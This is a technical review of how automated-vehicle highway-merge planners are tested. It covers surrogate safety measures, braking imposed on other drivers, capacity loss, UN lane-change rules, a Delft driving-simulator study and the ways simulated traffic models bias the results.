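Only the merge at 15 metres looks dangerous by time to collision at entry, but the merge at 3 metres leads to harder braking. Ranking the merges by headway correctly places the one at 3 metres as the worst, but it also places the one at 5 metres as worse than the one at 15. In the 5-metre merge, the ego vehicle is pulling away and the driver behind needs less than half as much braking as in the 15-metre merge.

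The brake threat number described by Westhofen and colleagues is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking available. At 1 or more, braking alone can't prevent a crash. If the car behind can brake at 8 m/s², the number after one second is 1.5 for the merge at 3 metres, 1.1 for the merge at 15 metres and about 0.5 for the other two.

Westhofen and colleagues consider time to collision well suited to car following within a lane but much less sensitive elsewhere, and they recommend using several measures together. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* feeds inverse headway, inverse time to collision and required deceleration into a neural network that responds to danger. For the merge at 3 metres, inverse time to collision and required deceleration would be zero at entry, but inverse headway would be high.

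Some measures do not assume that cars hold their speed. Worst time to collision is the shortest time in which two cars could touch, given every manoeuvre either could make. It would be short for the merge at 3 metres, but also for many ordinary situations, since cars in neighbouring lanes could always swerve into each other. It therefore misses few dangerous merges but raises many false alarms.

### Measures designed for merging

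Post-encroachment time, the time between one car leaving a shared area and another entering it, works well at a crossroads. On a ramp, however, the merging car never leaves the shared area, because it and the car behind it continue in the same lane. *Safety analysis of freeway on-ramp merging with the presence of autonomous vehicles* (Zhu and Tasic, 2021) therefore measures the time between the merging car reaching the merging point and the car behind it doing so, which it calls the "conflicting merging headway".

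The measure works even if the cars travel at the same speed. For the merge at 3 metres, with a merging car 4.5 metres long, the measure is 0.3 seconds from one front bumper to the other. Zhu and Tasic count values up to 1 second as near-crashes and values between 1 and 2 seconds as conflicts. They took these limits from studies of post-encroachment time, mostly because the two measures are based on the same idea.

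The measure was applied to 50,000 simulated merges for each of five mixes of human-driven and automated cars. The human drivers' behaviour was based mainly on a 15-minute recording of an on-ramp to Interstate 80 in California. With only human drivers, 1.5 percent of merges were near-crashes and another 38.5 percent were conflicts. With only automated cars, near-crashes almost disappeared and conflicts fell to 26 percent.

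A category that covers nearly two in five human merges can't be a close substitute for crashes, which are far rarer. Traffic in the recording moved at about 35 km/h, so 2 seconds is about 20 metres from one front bumper to the next, or some 15 metres of free road. Many drivers would consider that ordinary in busy traffic. The near-crash limit is more selective, but the simulation was least accurate for small headways. Below 2 seconds, it produced longer headways than the recording, so it probably undercounted close merges by human drivers.

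The result for automated cars depends heavily on assumptions. Zhu and Tasic had no recordings of automated cars, so they assumed that an automated car behind the merging one would brake to reach a headway of 1.1, 1.5 or 2.15 seconds. All three headways are above the near-crash limit, so near-crashes between automated cars happened only when the brakes failed, which they assumed happens once in 10,000 merges. The simulation therefore provides little evidence that real automated cars would have no near-crashes.

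The simulation is better evidence that the measure responds to aggressive driving. When the researchers let automated cars accept gaps 20 percent smaller, the average conflicting merging headway fell from 3.39 to 3.01 seconds. That change could easily have been undetectable in a collision count from a few hundred merges.

*Criticality Metrics Study for Safety Evaluation of Merge Driving Scenarios* (Imaseki, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a driver would need to react to avoid a predicted collision in a merging area. In tests on video of real merges from a near-miss database, this measure separated a critical situation from one in which drivers could easily avoid a collision.

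This is useful evidence because the merges were real and the measure distinguished between them, but it doesn't establish how often merges with a given score end in a crash. The result also depends on the reaction time assumed for the driver behind. Zhu and Tasic use an average human reaction time of 1.65 seconds, with a range of about 0.75 to 3.2. At the average, a driver following at 25 metres per second would need 41 metres rather than 25 to avoid a crash in the full stop described earlier.

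### How averages hide close merges

All these measures change from moment to moment, so a study has to reduce each run to one number and then combine the runs. Both steps can hide the close merges, which are the only ones that matter for safety. In the on-ramp test by Mustafa and colleagues, the probing planner's distance after merging averaged 6.98 metres, with a standard deviation of 6.22 metres. These figures don't show whether some merges were very close or a few left a very long gap.

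A longer average distance also didn't always mean fewer collisions. The probing planner kept the shortest average distance of the five and had no crashes, while predict-then-plan kept more than twice that distance and crashed twice. A planner that can tell when a driver will yield may need less room, and one that usually leaves a long gap can still crash in the few runs where it misjudges another driver. Studies should therefore report the distribution of the smallest distance or headway in each run, especially for the worst few percent of runs.

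*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* reports the share of time points at which a measure is past its danger threshold. This share suits that study, in which vehicles follow each other, but in a merge test it would favour slow planners. Suppose two planners each spend one second below the time-to-collision threshold, but one takes 10 seconds to merge and the other takes 30. Their shares are 10 percent and 3.3 percent, although both were in danger for the same amount of time.

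Counting the seconds themselves avoids this problem. Westhofen and colleagues describe a measure called time exposed time to collision, which is the total time a car spends below a chosen limit τ. A related measure also considers how far below the limit the car goes, by adding up

τ − TTC

over the time spent below it. With a limit of 3 seconds, one second at a time to collision of 2.9 adds 0.1, while one second at 0.5 adds 2.5. Neither measure registers the merge at 3 metres before the ego vehicle brakes, so a study would also need to report headway.

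Some planners already calculate a suitable margin while driving. SMART-Merge, for example, predicts two arrival times, and the difference between them is a form of post-encroachment time. Reporting the smallest difference in each run would take little extra work, but it would favour SMART-Merge, whose penalties already discourage small differences. Headway at entry would be a more independent check.

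### Whether near misses predict crashes

A surrogate measure can separate cautious merges from close ones and still predict the number of crashes poorly. Researchers disagree about how well these measures predict crashes, and the answer depends partly on how severe the near misses and crashes are.

The strongest recent support comes from *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a Virginia Tech report. The researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded everyday driving. They compared them with crashes and normal driving, and used machine learning to test which factors predicted them. They conclude that near-crashes are a practical substitute for crashes in studies of moderate- and high-severity events, but that their validity for extreme crashes needs further work.

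That exception matters for highway merging, where a collision at 90 km/h can kill. Near-crashes are also hard to rate for severity, because there is no impact, injury or damage to measure, and observers can disagree about how serious the same event was. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, another Virginia Tech study, describes both problems.

In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider surrogate measures, such as time to collision, reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash. They note that many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers have not agreed on a danger threshold above very low values. The relationship between near misses and crashes also changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design.

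The two positions are compatible. Near misses can have much the same causes as crashes, so they are useful for finding out what makes driving dangerous, even if nobody knows how many occur for each crash. A merge test mostly needs to rank planners. If one planner regularly leaves a headway of 0.2 seconds and another leaves 1.5 seconds in the same traffic, the first is almost certainly more dangerous, although we can't tell from the headways alone how many crashes it would have per million merges.

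Some researchers try to estimate that number with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the most extreme events on record to rarer ones. They fit a curve to the closest near misses and extend it to the point of contact. *Traffic conflict-based crash estimation models* (2025), a review by Feudjio Tezong, Isaac Ndumbe and colleagues, describes how the field has moved from simple regressions of crashes on near misses towards such methods. These methods can work without crash records, but Li, Cao and colleagues object that they rely on assumptions about the shape of the curve that are hard to check. There is little or no data to test the curve near the point of contact, where it matters most.

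In a test by Li and colleagues at Hunan University, a risk score and the crash count ranked planners differently. In medium traffic, PPO had an average cost of 0.03, close to the constrained planner's 0.02, but crashed about seven times compared with two. Dueling DQN, another learned planner, had a much higher average cost of 0.28 but crashed only about twice. Ranking the planners by average cost alone would put PPO well ahead of Dueling DQN. However, the score was not purely an estimate of crash risk, and with so few crashes the mismatch could be chance.

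Zhu and Tasic had no crash records against which to test their measure, conflicting merging headway, but they describe how such a test would work. Researchers would count close merges at many ramps, compare the counts with crashes at the same ramps, and check whether conflicting merging headway predicts crashes better than time to collision or post-encroachment time. Even if it did, the result would apply mainly to human drivers. Westhofen and colleagues note that suitable limits can differ between human-driven and automated cars, and an automated car may be better or worse than a person at recovering from a merge that leaves a 3-metre gap.

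## What a merge costs the other drivers

Success rate and time to merge measure only the ego vehicle's performance, so a planner can get a perfect score by forcing other drivers to brake. Suppose the ego vehicle enters the target lane at 20 m/s, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s, and then holds its speed. The driver behind must brake at 1.25 m/s² immediately, or at 2.5 m/s² after taking a second to react, according to the formula for required deceleration given earlier.

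Either figure is barely enough to avoid contact, and the driver behind then has to slow further to restore a normal distance. The test records a quick merge with no collision or boundary violation.

### Induced braking and delay

Induced braking is the deceleration that a merging vehicle imposes on the traffic behind it. Researchers can calculate how hard the following driver needed to brake, as above, or record how hard the simulated driver braked.

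Required braking and recorded braking can differ a lot. If the ego vehicle in the example accelerates at 2 m/s² after entering, it reaches 25 m/s in 2.5 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres. The driver behind could hold speed and never get closer than 3.75 metres, so the required braking is zero. Most drivers would brake anyway, because 3.75 metres at that speed is a headway of only 0.15 seconds. Recorded braking includes this reaction, but it also depends on the rules the simulated driver follows.

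The other effect is delay to following traffic, the total extra time that the drivers behind need because of the merge. Its unit is the vehicle-second, one vehicle held up for one second.

Any merge into a full lane delays the drivers behind, whichever planner is used, because the ego vehicle takes up a place in the lane. In traffic at 25 metres per second with headways of 0.8 seconds, each driver behind has to drop back by the 24.5 metres calculated earlier. This delays each of them by about one second, for a total of about 20 vehicle-seconds in an unbroken line of 20 cars.

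A slow entry adds to the delay. While the ego vehicle accelerates from 20 to 25 metres per second at 2 m/s², it falls 6.25 metres behind the traffic ahead, which delays each following driver by another quarter of a second. If it enters at 10 metres per second, it falls 56 metres behind and delays each of them by 2.25 seconds, a total of 45 vehicle-seconds for the line of 20.

Time to merge doesn't measure any of these effects on other drivers, and a longer time may not delay anyone. A car that spends four more seconds on the ramp at the speed of traffic travels as far as it would have in the main lane.

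### Why the quickest merge can be the most costly

*Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (Tang and Hu, 2025) calculates how much slow merges reduce a highway's traffic flow. A car that enters below the speed of the traffic becomes a moving bottleneck. Drivers behind it slow down, and a wave of braking travels back along the lane. Once the merging car reaches full speed, a second wave follows in which drivers speed up again, and everyone caught between the two waves loses time.

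Let v_u be the speed of the traffic, v_M the speed at which the car merges, a its acceleration and r the number of cars merging per second. The share of the highway's capacity lost is

θ = r (v_u − v_M)² / (2 a v_u).

The fraction without r is the length in seconds of the empty stretch that opens in front of each merging car while it gets up to speed. Multiplying by r gives the share of time when no car passes. The loss grows with the square of the speed difference, so halving the difference cuts the loss to a quarter.

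The formula's predictions were within about 5 percent of the flows recorded on Interstate 80 in California, where cars merged at about 24 km/h into traffic doing 48. In the first recording, it predicted 1,174 vehicles an hour and the actual flow was 1,120. Ignoring the loss would have given 1,538. In the second, it predicted 1,230 and the actual flow was 1,294. Both recordings come from the same place on the same day, so they are a limited check, but the errors go in opposite directions and do not suggest a consistent bias.

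Tang and Hu then simulated a faster road, with traffic at 105 km/h, a ramp limit of 56 km/h and a merge lane 150 metres long. The road carried 1,600 vehicles an hour, 15 percent of them from the ramp. By their formula, a car that merges at 56 km/h leaves a 1.6-second gap in traffic, and if every car merged at that speed, the highway would lose about 11 percent of its capacity. Merging at 80 km/h would cut the loss to under 3 percent.

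A car that uses the whole merge lane and accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches the end of the lane 6.7 seconds after passing the soft nose, at about 104 km/h. If it instead moves into the main lane at the soft nose and accelerates at the same rate, its time to merge is 6.7 seconds shorter. But it passes the end of the merge lane no sooner, and it has slowed the drivers behind it.

The researchers compared three strategies over 1,000 random patterns of traffic. The early strategy takes the first acceptable gap. The late strategy waits until the end of the merge lane. The third computes the best place and speed for merging by working backwards from the end of the manoeuvre, weighing delay against crash risk. The crash-risk index adds up the required deceleration of every driver the merge affects, so it includes braking further down the line. (The formula leaves out the 2, like those in two papers mentioned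 earlier, but this does not change the order of the strategies.)

| Strategy | Delay | Crash-risk index |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 141 vehicle-seconds | 6.62 |
| Late | 131 vehicle-seconds | 5.77 |
| Computed, to minimise delay | 120 vehicle-seconds | 5.37 |

The early strategy, which would have the shortest time to merge, did worst on both measures. When the researchers left the capacity loss out of the model, the delay under the computed strategy was still 115 vehicle-seconds, so most of the delay seems to come from the amount of traffic. If the same 115 applies to the other two strategies, the early strategy added 26 vehicle-seconds, the late one 16 and the computed one 5.

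The test favoured the computed strategy, because Tang and Hu scored all three strategies with the model that it was designed to optimise. They also had to reprogram the other two from published descriptions. Their comparison of early and late merging is more convincing, because they designed neither strategy.

A car that waits may also have to force its way in at the end of the lane, because in the model a faster merging car needs a longer gap and is less likely to find one. With the settings used, the required headway rises from 9.0 seconds at 56 km/h to 11.2 seconds at 105 km/h. In randomly spaced traffic, about 3.4 percent of headways are long enough for the slower merge and 1.4 percent for the faster one.

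These gaps are very long because the formula gives both the merging car and the one behind it time to brake to a complete stop, regardless of how similar their speeds are. It describes a cautious driver in moderate traffic, and a planner that followed it would never merge into a lane with headways of 0.8 seconds. A merging car can run out of ramp, but how much that risk rises with speed depends on the planner's safety rule.

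A long merge time is not good in itself, because a planner that enters late at low speed delays traffic as much as one that enters early at low speed. The speed difference at entry is what matters to the drivers behind, and researchers could report it next to the time to merge.

### Recording the speed of another car

A few studies measure the effect on other vehicles. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner that accelerates the car on the ramp and monitors how the nearest driver in the main lane responds. If that driver speeds up, the planner raises its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness and may choose a gap further back. The planner is based on evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people adjust their choices step by step instead of working out the best one in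 advance.

Each test lasted ten seconds and had five cars on the main road, all starting at 10 metres per second. The researchers ran 100 tests per planner and recorded the final speed of one main-road car to gauge how much the merge had slowed traffic.

| Planner | Collisions | Final speed of the main-road car | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary game | 0% | 9.12 m/s | 0.25 m/s³ |
| Players choose simultaneously | 0% | 8.75 m/s | 0.31 m/s³ |
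| One player leads, the other follows | 1% | 8.41 m/s | 0.31 m/s³ |
| Game over sampled paths | 6% | 7.88 m/s | 0.42 m/s³ |

The first two planners both had no collisions, but they differed in the final speeds. The paper describes the difference as a 4 percent improvement, but if the car would otherwise have stayed at 10 metres per second, it lost 30 percent less speed with one planner than with the other (0.88 versus 1.25 metres per second).

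The choice of car is odd, however, because according to the starting positions in the paper, it was the closest of the five to the merge point and so at the front of the line. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the ego vehicle merged behind this car, where a merge should hardly affect it. The last car in the line would have been a better choice. Final speed is also a weak measure of delay, because a driver may brake hard, recover within ten seconds and finish at full speed. Each following car's lowest speed, or the distance it lost, would reflect the braking.

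### The Delft experiment

Speeds and braking do not show how a merge feels to the person in the other car. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) studied this at Delft University of Technology in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. They argue that researchers design interaction-aware planners to deal with people but rarely ask those people about the result.

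Twenty licensed drivers, most of them students and researchers at the university, took part in pairs. Each had a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. They could not talk to each other. The road had one highway lane and a merge lane, with a speed limit of 80 km/h. At first the cars held their speed automatically, so the experimenters could control how they arrived at the merge. Both drivers took control at the same moment, at the start of the merge lane.

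After ten practice runs, each participant drove 40 trials in random order. In ten, they drove on the highway while their partner merged, and in another ten they swapped roles. In the other 20, an automated car took one of those two roles. The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other. The automated cars used an interaction-aware planner by Sadigh and colleagues, which the Delft team had adjusted for the simulator.

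Participants pressed buttons on the wheel to show how safe they felt. The headset recorded how long they looked at the other car, which the researchers took as a sign of mental effort. The researchers also gave them a questionnaire about differences between cars of different colours, without mentioning in it that two of the colours belonged to automated cars. The simulator recorded collisions and who went first.

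By the usual measures, the automated car did about as well as a person. With 200 trials in each situation, human drivers collided with each other three times and with the automated car eleven times, a difference that was not statistically significant. The driver on the highway usually stayed in front, whoever was merging. The order changed significantly only when the participants merged, and they apparently got in ahead less often when the car on the highway was automated.

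The other measures were less favourable. Participants looked at the automated car for significantly longer than at the human-driven one, from both the highway and the ramp. When the merging car crossed the line, they reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often than with a human driver. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. They described the automated cars as abrupt, aggressive or hard to read, and one wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

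The thirteen also changed how they drove. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of a car they expected to drive badly. Seven became more careful and kept their distance or let the other car go first, and one reported only a slight change. The way a planner drives could therefore affect how willing people are to make room for it next time.

Scarì and colleagues conclude that anyone using the usual measures would have judged the automated car comparable to a human driver. That fairly describes how researchers use such measures, but the experiment was too small to show that the automated car was as safe. If both kinds of driver were equally likely to crash and the trials were independent, a split of collisions at least as uneven as three to eleven would occur by chance only about 6 percent of the time. The researchers also left the collisions out of their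 analysis of gaze and feelings, so those results exclude the worst encounters.

In half of the encounters with the automated car, the human was merging and the automated car was already on the highway, so the results are only partly about automated merging. The researchers link the loss of perceived safety mainly to the trials in which the human merged. The longer gaze is the clearest evidence that an automated merge is more demanding for the driver already on the highway.

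Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated or blurred the differences. The cars had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads, and the headsets were tiring. Network delays may have shifted the cars slightly. The questions about colour could have prompted people to remember differences they had barely noticed. The findings also concern only one planner, retuned for one simulator. Still, the participants did not know that any car was automated, so prejudice against self-driving cars cannot easily explain what they reported.

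### How much braking is fair

Some induced braking is normal, though, and human drivers make each other brake every day. In a lane with headways of 0.8 seconds, a test that failed planners for slowing anyone down would fail all of them. In Germany, Scarì and colleagues note, it is customary to let cars merge onto the highway, while drivers elsewhere may expect it less.

Regulators also accept that merging can affect other drivers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft regulations contained a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April the United Kingdom proposed guidance that normal interaction does not break this requirement, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Its examples include using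 an on-ramp, where other drivers have to adapt their speed.

Two older UN regulations limit how hard a car changing lanes may make an approaching vehicle brake. Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems. Under this regulation, the car should aim not to make the approaching vehicle slow down, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent. Where traffic makes it necessary, the car may cause that vehicle to decelerate at no more than 3 m/s², and the distance between the two must never fall below what the car travels in one second. The limit rises to 3.7 m/s² when the car is bringing itself to a safe stop after a problem. Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has the same 3 m/s² limit and also applies it to slip roads, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

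The calculation allows the approaching driver 0.4 seconds from the start of the lane change before braking, or 1.4 seconds if the car's sensors have not had a full view of the approaching vehicle for long enough. If the ego vehicle holds a speed v and the approaching car is faster by Δv, the distance between them at the start must be at least

v × 1 s + Δv × 0.4 s + Δv² / (2 × 3 m/s²).

The merge at the beginning of this section needs a gap of 20 + 2 + 4.2, or about 26 metres. It fails because it leaves far less than a one-second distance, even though the required braking of 1.25 m/s² was well under the limit. It would still fail if the ego vehicle had started to move over two seconds before entering the lane, when it was 20 metres ahead. The following table applies the rule to a car approaching at 25 metres per second and compares the result with the braking needed to avoid contact from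 10 metres.

| Ego vehicle's speed | Braking needed from 10 m, at once | Braking needed after one second | Distance the UN rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | None | None | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 26 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s² | Too late | 36 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.25 m/s² | Too late | 54 m |

Under the UN rule, a car that matches the speed of the traffic needs less room behind it, the opposite of what Tang and Hu assume. On their road, the distance needed behind falls from 52 metres for a merge at 56 km/h to 29 metres at 105 km/h. Even with a one-second distance to the car ahead added to each, the faster merge needs less road in total. A planner that follows the rule therefore has two reasons to use the ramp to accelerate.

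Forced merging remains possible under the rule, because Regulation No. 157 lets a car begin the procedure if it expects enough space to become available shortly. In the earlier example of 20-metre gaps at 25 metres per second, a following driver who slows at 1 m/s² takes about 6.8 seconds to open the one-second distance that the rule requires, with the merging car 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead. On a 256-metre ramp, that leaves about three and a half seconds to move across. The example shows that a planner can request space without taking it by force, although this works only if the driver starts to yield almost at once.

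A braking limit of 3 m/s² makes sense as a ceiling in merge tests but is a poor target, because a planner that made someone brake at 2.9 m/s² on every merge would meet it. For braking below the ceiling, researchers could publish the range that each planner imposed and compare it with human merges on the same ramp, as the Delft team did with gaze. They would also need to count how many drivers had to slow down, because braking at 2 m/s² for a second is a small nuisance to one person but may spread from car to car in dense traffic.

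### A crash behind the driver who yields

A merge does the most harm when a driver makes room and is then struck from behind. Suppose a driver slows from 25 to 20 metres per second to let the ego vehicle in, and the next driver follows 20 metres behind. If the next driver takes 1.65 seconds to react, the average that Zhu and Tasic use, and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 8.25 metres and the cars don't collide. If the ego vehicle instead enters at 10 metres per second and the yielding driver has to slow to that speed, the gap would shrink by almost 25 metres, so the cars would collide unless the next driver brakes harder.

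The ego vehicle hits no one in either case. Traffic law usually puts most of the blame on the driver who runs into the car in front, and a driver who follows at 0.8 seconds with a reaction time of 1.65 seconds has left too little room. But following that closely would not have led to a crash if the ego vehicle had been going faster. The driver who yielded is the least to blame of the three.

A planner's designers need to know what caused a collision even when the law settles who was at fault. A proposal by SAE International for the new UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision during testing in which an automated driving system is "involved". If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it has dealt with the problem. The proposal's weakness is that "involved" may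 not cover a crash between two other cars.

Unlike a real crash, a simulated one can be run again without the ego vehicle, keeping the other drivers and their random choices the same. If the crash disappears, the merge contributed to it. To judge how much, researchers can use the braking calculation suggested earlier for collisions from behind. If the merge required another driver to brake at more than 3 m/s², the crash should count as the planner's failure, but if it required only 1 m/s² and the driver braked at 6 m/s², the planner contributed much less.

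## How the simulated traffic shapes the result

Whether a forced merge succeeds depends largely on the driver behind the gap, which in a simulation is software. In *Bench4Merge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested one learned planner in two kinds of traffic. The planner merged in 85 percent of runs when the other drivers followed a fixed rule, but in only 35 to 55 percent when they were controlled by a neural network trained on recorded driving.

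Researchers can replay a recording of real traffic, give each car a rule to follow, or train a model on recordings and let it drive the cars. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses all three methods to test planners in the same recorded scenes. Each method can make a merge easier or harder than it would be on a real road.

### Replayed recordings

Replayed cars have realistic speeds and spacing, but they do not respond to the ego vehicle. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes a widely used set of driving tests called nuPlan, notes that such a simulation quickly diverges from reality once the planner departs from what the recorded driver did. During a merge, a replayed car will drive into an ego vehicle that has entered ahead of it, even if light braking would have prevented the crash.

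Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested an early planner and a later one on the same 75 German merges, replayed from a collection of drone films called highD. The recordings cover about half an hour of one Wednesday morning in July 2018. Both planners merged every time, and the later test also counted hitting the road boundary as a failure. The recorded cars could not react to either planner, as the researchers acknowledge.

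That should make the test harder, but the recordings also help the planner. In every case, a human driver merged, so the traffic includes a gap that was big enough, along with any room that other drivers made. In one example, a driver on the highway changes lanes to let the human in, and the ego vehicle sees the lane change and merges into the room made for the human. If it had tried a different gap, or arrived several seconds earlier, nobody would have made room.

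Replay also favours planners that do not account for their own influence on other drivers. The early planner estimates what each driver intends, but Li and colleagues point out that it does not predict how drivers will react to its moves. Drivers in replayed traffic do not react, so p(Y | H), the forecast that causes freezing in live traffic, is the right one to use. A planner that predicts a driver will yield is wrong unless that driver yielded in the recording. The 75 successes therefore show that the planners can fit into real traffic patterns, but not whether they can negotiate with a driver.

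### How a rule-based driver sets its speed

Most rule-based traffic uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000, or a variant of it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, give its formula for a car's acceleration:

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

The desired gap s* is

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))).

The symbols have the following meanings:

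- v is the car's speed and v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- s is the free road to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster the driver is going than that car.
- s₀ is the smallest gap the driver accepts in standing traffic, and T is the headway the driver wants.
- a is the strongest acceleration, b is comfortable braking, and δ sets how soon acceleration fades as the car nears v₀.

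At each step, the simulator calculates the desired gap and compares it with the actual one. Suppose a and b are 2 m/s², v₀ is 30 m/s, δ is 4, s₀ is 2 metres and T is 1 second. A driver at 25 m/s behind a car at the same speed has a desired gap of 27 metres. If the actual gap is also 27 metres, the formula gives gentle braking of about 1 m/s², because the driver is also close to the preferred speed. The car drops back until the gap is about 38 metres, where the formula gives zero acceleration.

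Both s and Δv refer to the car ahead in the same lane. The formula does not include an ego vehicle on the ramp, even one that is alongside with its indicator on, so the highway driver behaves as if the ramp were empty.

This changes abruptly when the simulator starts to treat the ego vehicle as the car ahead. In the merge from the previous section, the ego vehicle enters at 20 m/s, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. The rear car's desired gap jumps to 58 metres, and the formula gives a braking rate of 67 m/s², almost seven times the acceleration of gravity. In a simulator that updates ten times a second, the rear car would be moving more slowly than the ego vehicle after one step.

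Even if a simulator caps braking at a realistic 8 m/s², the simulated driver reacts instantly and needs only 1.6 metres to match speeds, so the merge looks routine. A person who takes 1.65 seconds to react would use up more than 8 of the 10 metres available before braking, and would then have to brake at about 7 m/s² to narrowly avoid a crash.

Basic IDM traffic is therefore too hard on planners that wait for someone to make room and too easy on planners that cut in. Zhou and colleagues write that the model is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety because it avoids collisions by design, as long as the necessary braking is physically possible. A low collision rate in such traffic may be due to the other drivers' perfect reactions.

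For the 160 cases in their first set, Mohammadnejad and colleagues used CarMaker's standard car-following model, which also reacts only to the vehicle in front. SMART-Merge assumes that other cars will keep their lane and speed, and in this traffic they mostly do until the ego vehicle is in front of them, which may help to explain why it succeeded. However, the researchers note that their traffic models leave out emergency braking and sudden lane changes, so a planner that cut in too close would get less help from other cars than it would under the basic formula.

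### Drivers that make room

Several researchers have changed the model so that drivers can respond before the ego vehicle is in their lane. The simplest change lets a driver treat an ego vehicle that is still on the ramp as the car ahead. Liu and colleagues do this for drivers who intend to yield. Whether a driver intends to yield does not depend on anything the ego vehicle does, so the planner has to recognise which drivers will yield but never has to persuade the others to.

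In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, the response depends on timing. The simulator estimates when each car will reach the merge point if it holds its speed. The driver yields if

t_ego < c × t_driver,

where c is a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. For example, if the driver is 4 seconds from the merge point and the ego vehicle is 60 metres from it at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle will arrive in 3 seconds. Drivers with c above 0.75 make room. A driver with c = 0 ignores the ego vehicle until it has passed the merge point.

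If the ego vehicle speeds up to 25 m/s, its arrival time falls to 2.4 seconds and every driver with c above 0.6 yields. The rule has no randomness, so a program that trains on thousands of merges can learn that speeding toward the merge point makes simulated drivers yield. Some real drivers would respond by closing the gap.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* gives each driver a weight for attention to the ego vehicle, from about 1 for an attentive driver to nearly 0 for one who ignores it.

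In the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, drivers notice another car only when it is within about 15 centimetres of the edge of their lane. They then make a new decision at every step about whether to slow down, so a driver with a 10 percent chance of slowing at each step has a 93 percent chance of slowing at least once in five seconds. Once the ego vehicle is directly in front, every driver gives way. The program Saxena and colleagues trained learned to edge repeatedly into the lane, which suits these rules well, but the benchmark does not show whether this tactic would work as well on people.

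The Merge Reactive Intelligent Driver Model (MR-IDM) has a better claim to realism, because its developers used a large set of real merges to tune how its drivers yield. It originally covered only speeding up and slowing down, but Holley and colleagues later ran it together with models of when a highway driver changes lanes for a merging car. Mohammadnejad and colleagues used MR-IDM for their 50 cases with varied density, but weakened its reactions to imitate aggressive drivers. This makes merging harder, but it also moves the traffic away from the average behaviour in the real merges used to tune the model.

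### Two hundred merges in CARLA

The Michigan planner's 200 successes in the CARLA simulator are weaker evidence against this concern than they appear. Fifty of them came from traffic with zero probability of yielding, but that setting is less significant than it sounds.

Li and colleagues created the zero-probability setting by leaving every car under CARLA's standard traffic controller, which does not interpret other drivers' intentions and is therefore unlikely to yield. In the three other settings, each car near the ramp had some probability of switching to a variant of IDM that treats the ego vehicle as the car ahead. "Zero probability" therefore means that no driver makes room out of courtesy, but drivers may still slow down if the ego vehicle is already in front of them. The researchers describe the traffic as reactive, and in their main example one car slows because it has come too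 close to the car ahead.

In that example, the ego vehicle first tries to enter between the first and second cars and gives up. The second car then speeds up and the third slows down, which widens the gap between them, and the ego vehicle merges there. The planner did well to abandon a bad attempt and find a better one, but the traffic produced the gap, so the run does not show that the planner could have made an unwilling driver yield.

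The traffic was also fairly sparse and slow. The reported density for this example was 0.055 vehicles per metre, or one car every 18 metres, and the reported flow was 0.3646 vehicles per second, or one car every 2.7 seconds. Dividing flow by density gives an average speed of about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). The true speed may have been somewhat higher, because cars already beside the ramp at the start count towards the density but may not count towards the flow. At one point the ego vehicle slowed to 2 m/s or less.

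If the cars are 4.5 metres long, the average gap is 13.7 metres. Another car can fit into that gap without any driver yielding, leaving 4.6 metres at each end, or about 0.7 seconds at that speed.

### What "dense" means

Traffic described as "dense" varies widely between papers. The table compares the space between cars with the space a 4.5-metre car needs to keep half a second of free road at each end. The last column shows how much other drivers would have to widen the gap.

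| Test | Speed of traffic | Free road between cars | Extra room needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadnejad and colleagues, varied density | 15.3 m/s (55 km/h) | 3.8 to 46 m | 0 to 16 m |
| Saxena and colleagues | 2 to 5 m/s | 0.5 to 3 m | 3.5 to 9 m |
| Li and colleagues, CARLA example | About 6.6 m/s | About 13.7 m on average | None at the average gap |

Saxena and colleagues use the smallest gaps, but the tightest cases in SMART-Merge's second set need the most extra room, because a car travels farther in half a second at 55 km/h. The 0.25-second headway in those cases must refer to the free road between cars, because the cars would overlap if it were measured from one front bumper to the next.

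The 55 km/h is also only the speed drivers aimed for. In IDM, the first two terms cancel when a car reaches its desired speed, leaving only the braking term, so a car in a queue always settles at a lower speed. If the same holds for MR-IDM, cars in the densest cases may have been going much slower than 55 km/h.

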